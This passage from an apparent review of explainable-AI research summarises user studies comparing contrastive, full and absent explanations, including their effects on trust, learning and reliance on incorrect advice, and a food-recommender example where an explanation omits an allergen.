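*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared contrastive explanations with full ones and with none. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose such an agent wants coffee and gets its own staff card so it can use the office kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that Ann, whose office also has a coffee machine, was out. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" leaves out the reasons that don't affect the choice between the two cards and gives only two: the agent's own card was available, and it prefers using its own.

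Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people recruited online, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Depending on their group, they saw full, contrastive or no explanations. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
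| Trust in the robot, out of 5 | Median 3.5 against 3.0 (p = 0.009) |
| Trust in the drone, out of 5 | Median 3.67 against 3.17 (p = 0.042) |
| Quality of the explanation | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, neither in two |

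The result for understanding is weak because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. Winikoff also cites an earlier study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and others, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive explanations did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

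Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read nothing, although the system had behaved properly. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence. The study used only trustworthy systems, so it couldn't test whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in a system that was making a mistake.

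In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the foil was badly chosen. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by tossing it in the air. Both actions require the pancake to be ready, so the method left out that reason, which anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed.

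### Learning from a contrast

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured what people learned. Zana Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

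The researchers found the foil by training a model on choices other people had made without help. A program then scored both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into text. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The last five measured learning, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Group | Correct in the last five questions | Correct while receiving help |
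|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 56% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | not given |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 57% |

People who saw a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations, though the effect was fairly small (d = 0.35, 95% CI 0.11 to 0.60). The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was often a reasonable choice, and that a random medical treatment would be a much worse comparison.

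A person's own answer should be the most relevant foil, but people whose own answers were used this way did not learn significantly more than people given one-sided explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a predicted foil. People may not enjoy having an AI explain why their answer was worse. This complicates the advice to ask users for their foil, although asking someone which dish they had in mind is different from criticising a decision they have already made.

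The questions tested learning just minutes after the help ended, so it's unclear how long the gains last. The participants were also members of the public working on a simple task.

### When the AI is wrong

Better learning did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues set their simulated AI to be right about 71% of the time. When it was wrong, people followed it in 58% of cases, whether they had read one-sided explanations or contrastive ones with a predicted foil. Across all the groups with AI help, people answered 14% of the questions the AI got wrong correctly, compared with 29% for people who had no AI.

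The design may partly explain this. Whenever the AI suggested the wrong exercise, the foil was even less suitable, so the contrast made the wrong suggestion look good. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied less on the AI's incorrect verdicts when explanations gave evidence both for and against a claim. A contrast may help people catch mistakes only if it includes a fair case for an alternative that could be right.

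Two 2026 experiments with other kinds of explanation also found that explanations did more to make people accept an AI's advice than to help them notice its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions with advice alone, and in 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, with no detectable improvement in rejecting wrong advice. The AI had been right in about two thirds of the cases where people overrode it.

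In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions with an AI's help and received explanations written in different styles, or none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03).

The danger with the food recommender is that its answer can make an unsafe dish sound carefully chosen. For example, the printed query returns milk as a reason against the broccoli soup, although the squash soup also contains milk.

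### Missing comparisons

Contextual explanations have less experimental support than contrastive ones. Testing them would require giving everyone the same recommendation and adding the context for only some people. Lewis and colleagues describe a trial in Kenya that comes close to this. It covered more than 39,000 patient visits and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a language model that had summaries of the relevant guidelines. Clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. But the other clinicians had neither the model's advice nor the guideline summaries, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the context.

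None of the studies described here tests whether answers fetched by query from a knowledge base work better than simpler ones. The competency questions were not tested with users, the dashboard took its guideline answers from text, and the contrasts in the two experiments came from a tree of goals and a scoring formula.

For the soups, such an experiment could give everyone the same recommendations and vary only what comes with them: nothing, a list of ingredients with the user's allergens in bold, the sentence built from the query's answer, or an answer that a language model writes from the same data. Some of the recommended dishes should contain an allergen, to test whether people notice. The ingredient list could well be as useful as the query's answer, because it would show UserA the milk in the squash soup, which the query's answer leaves out.
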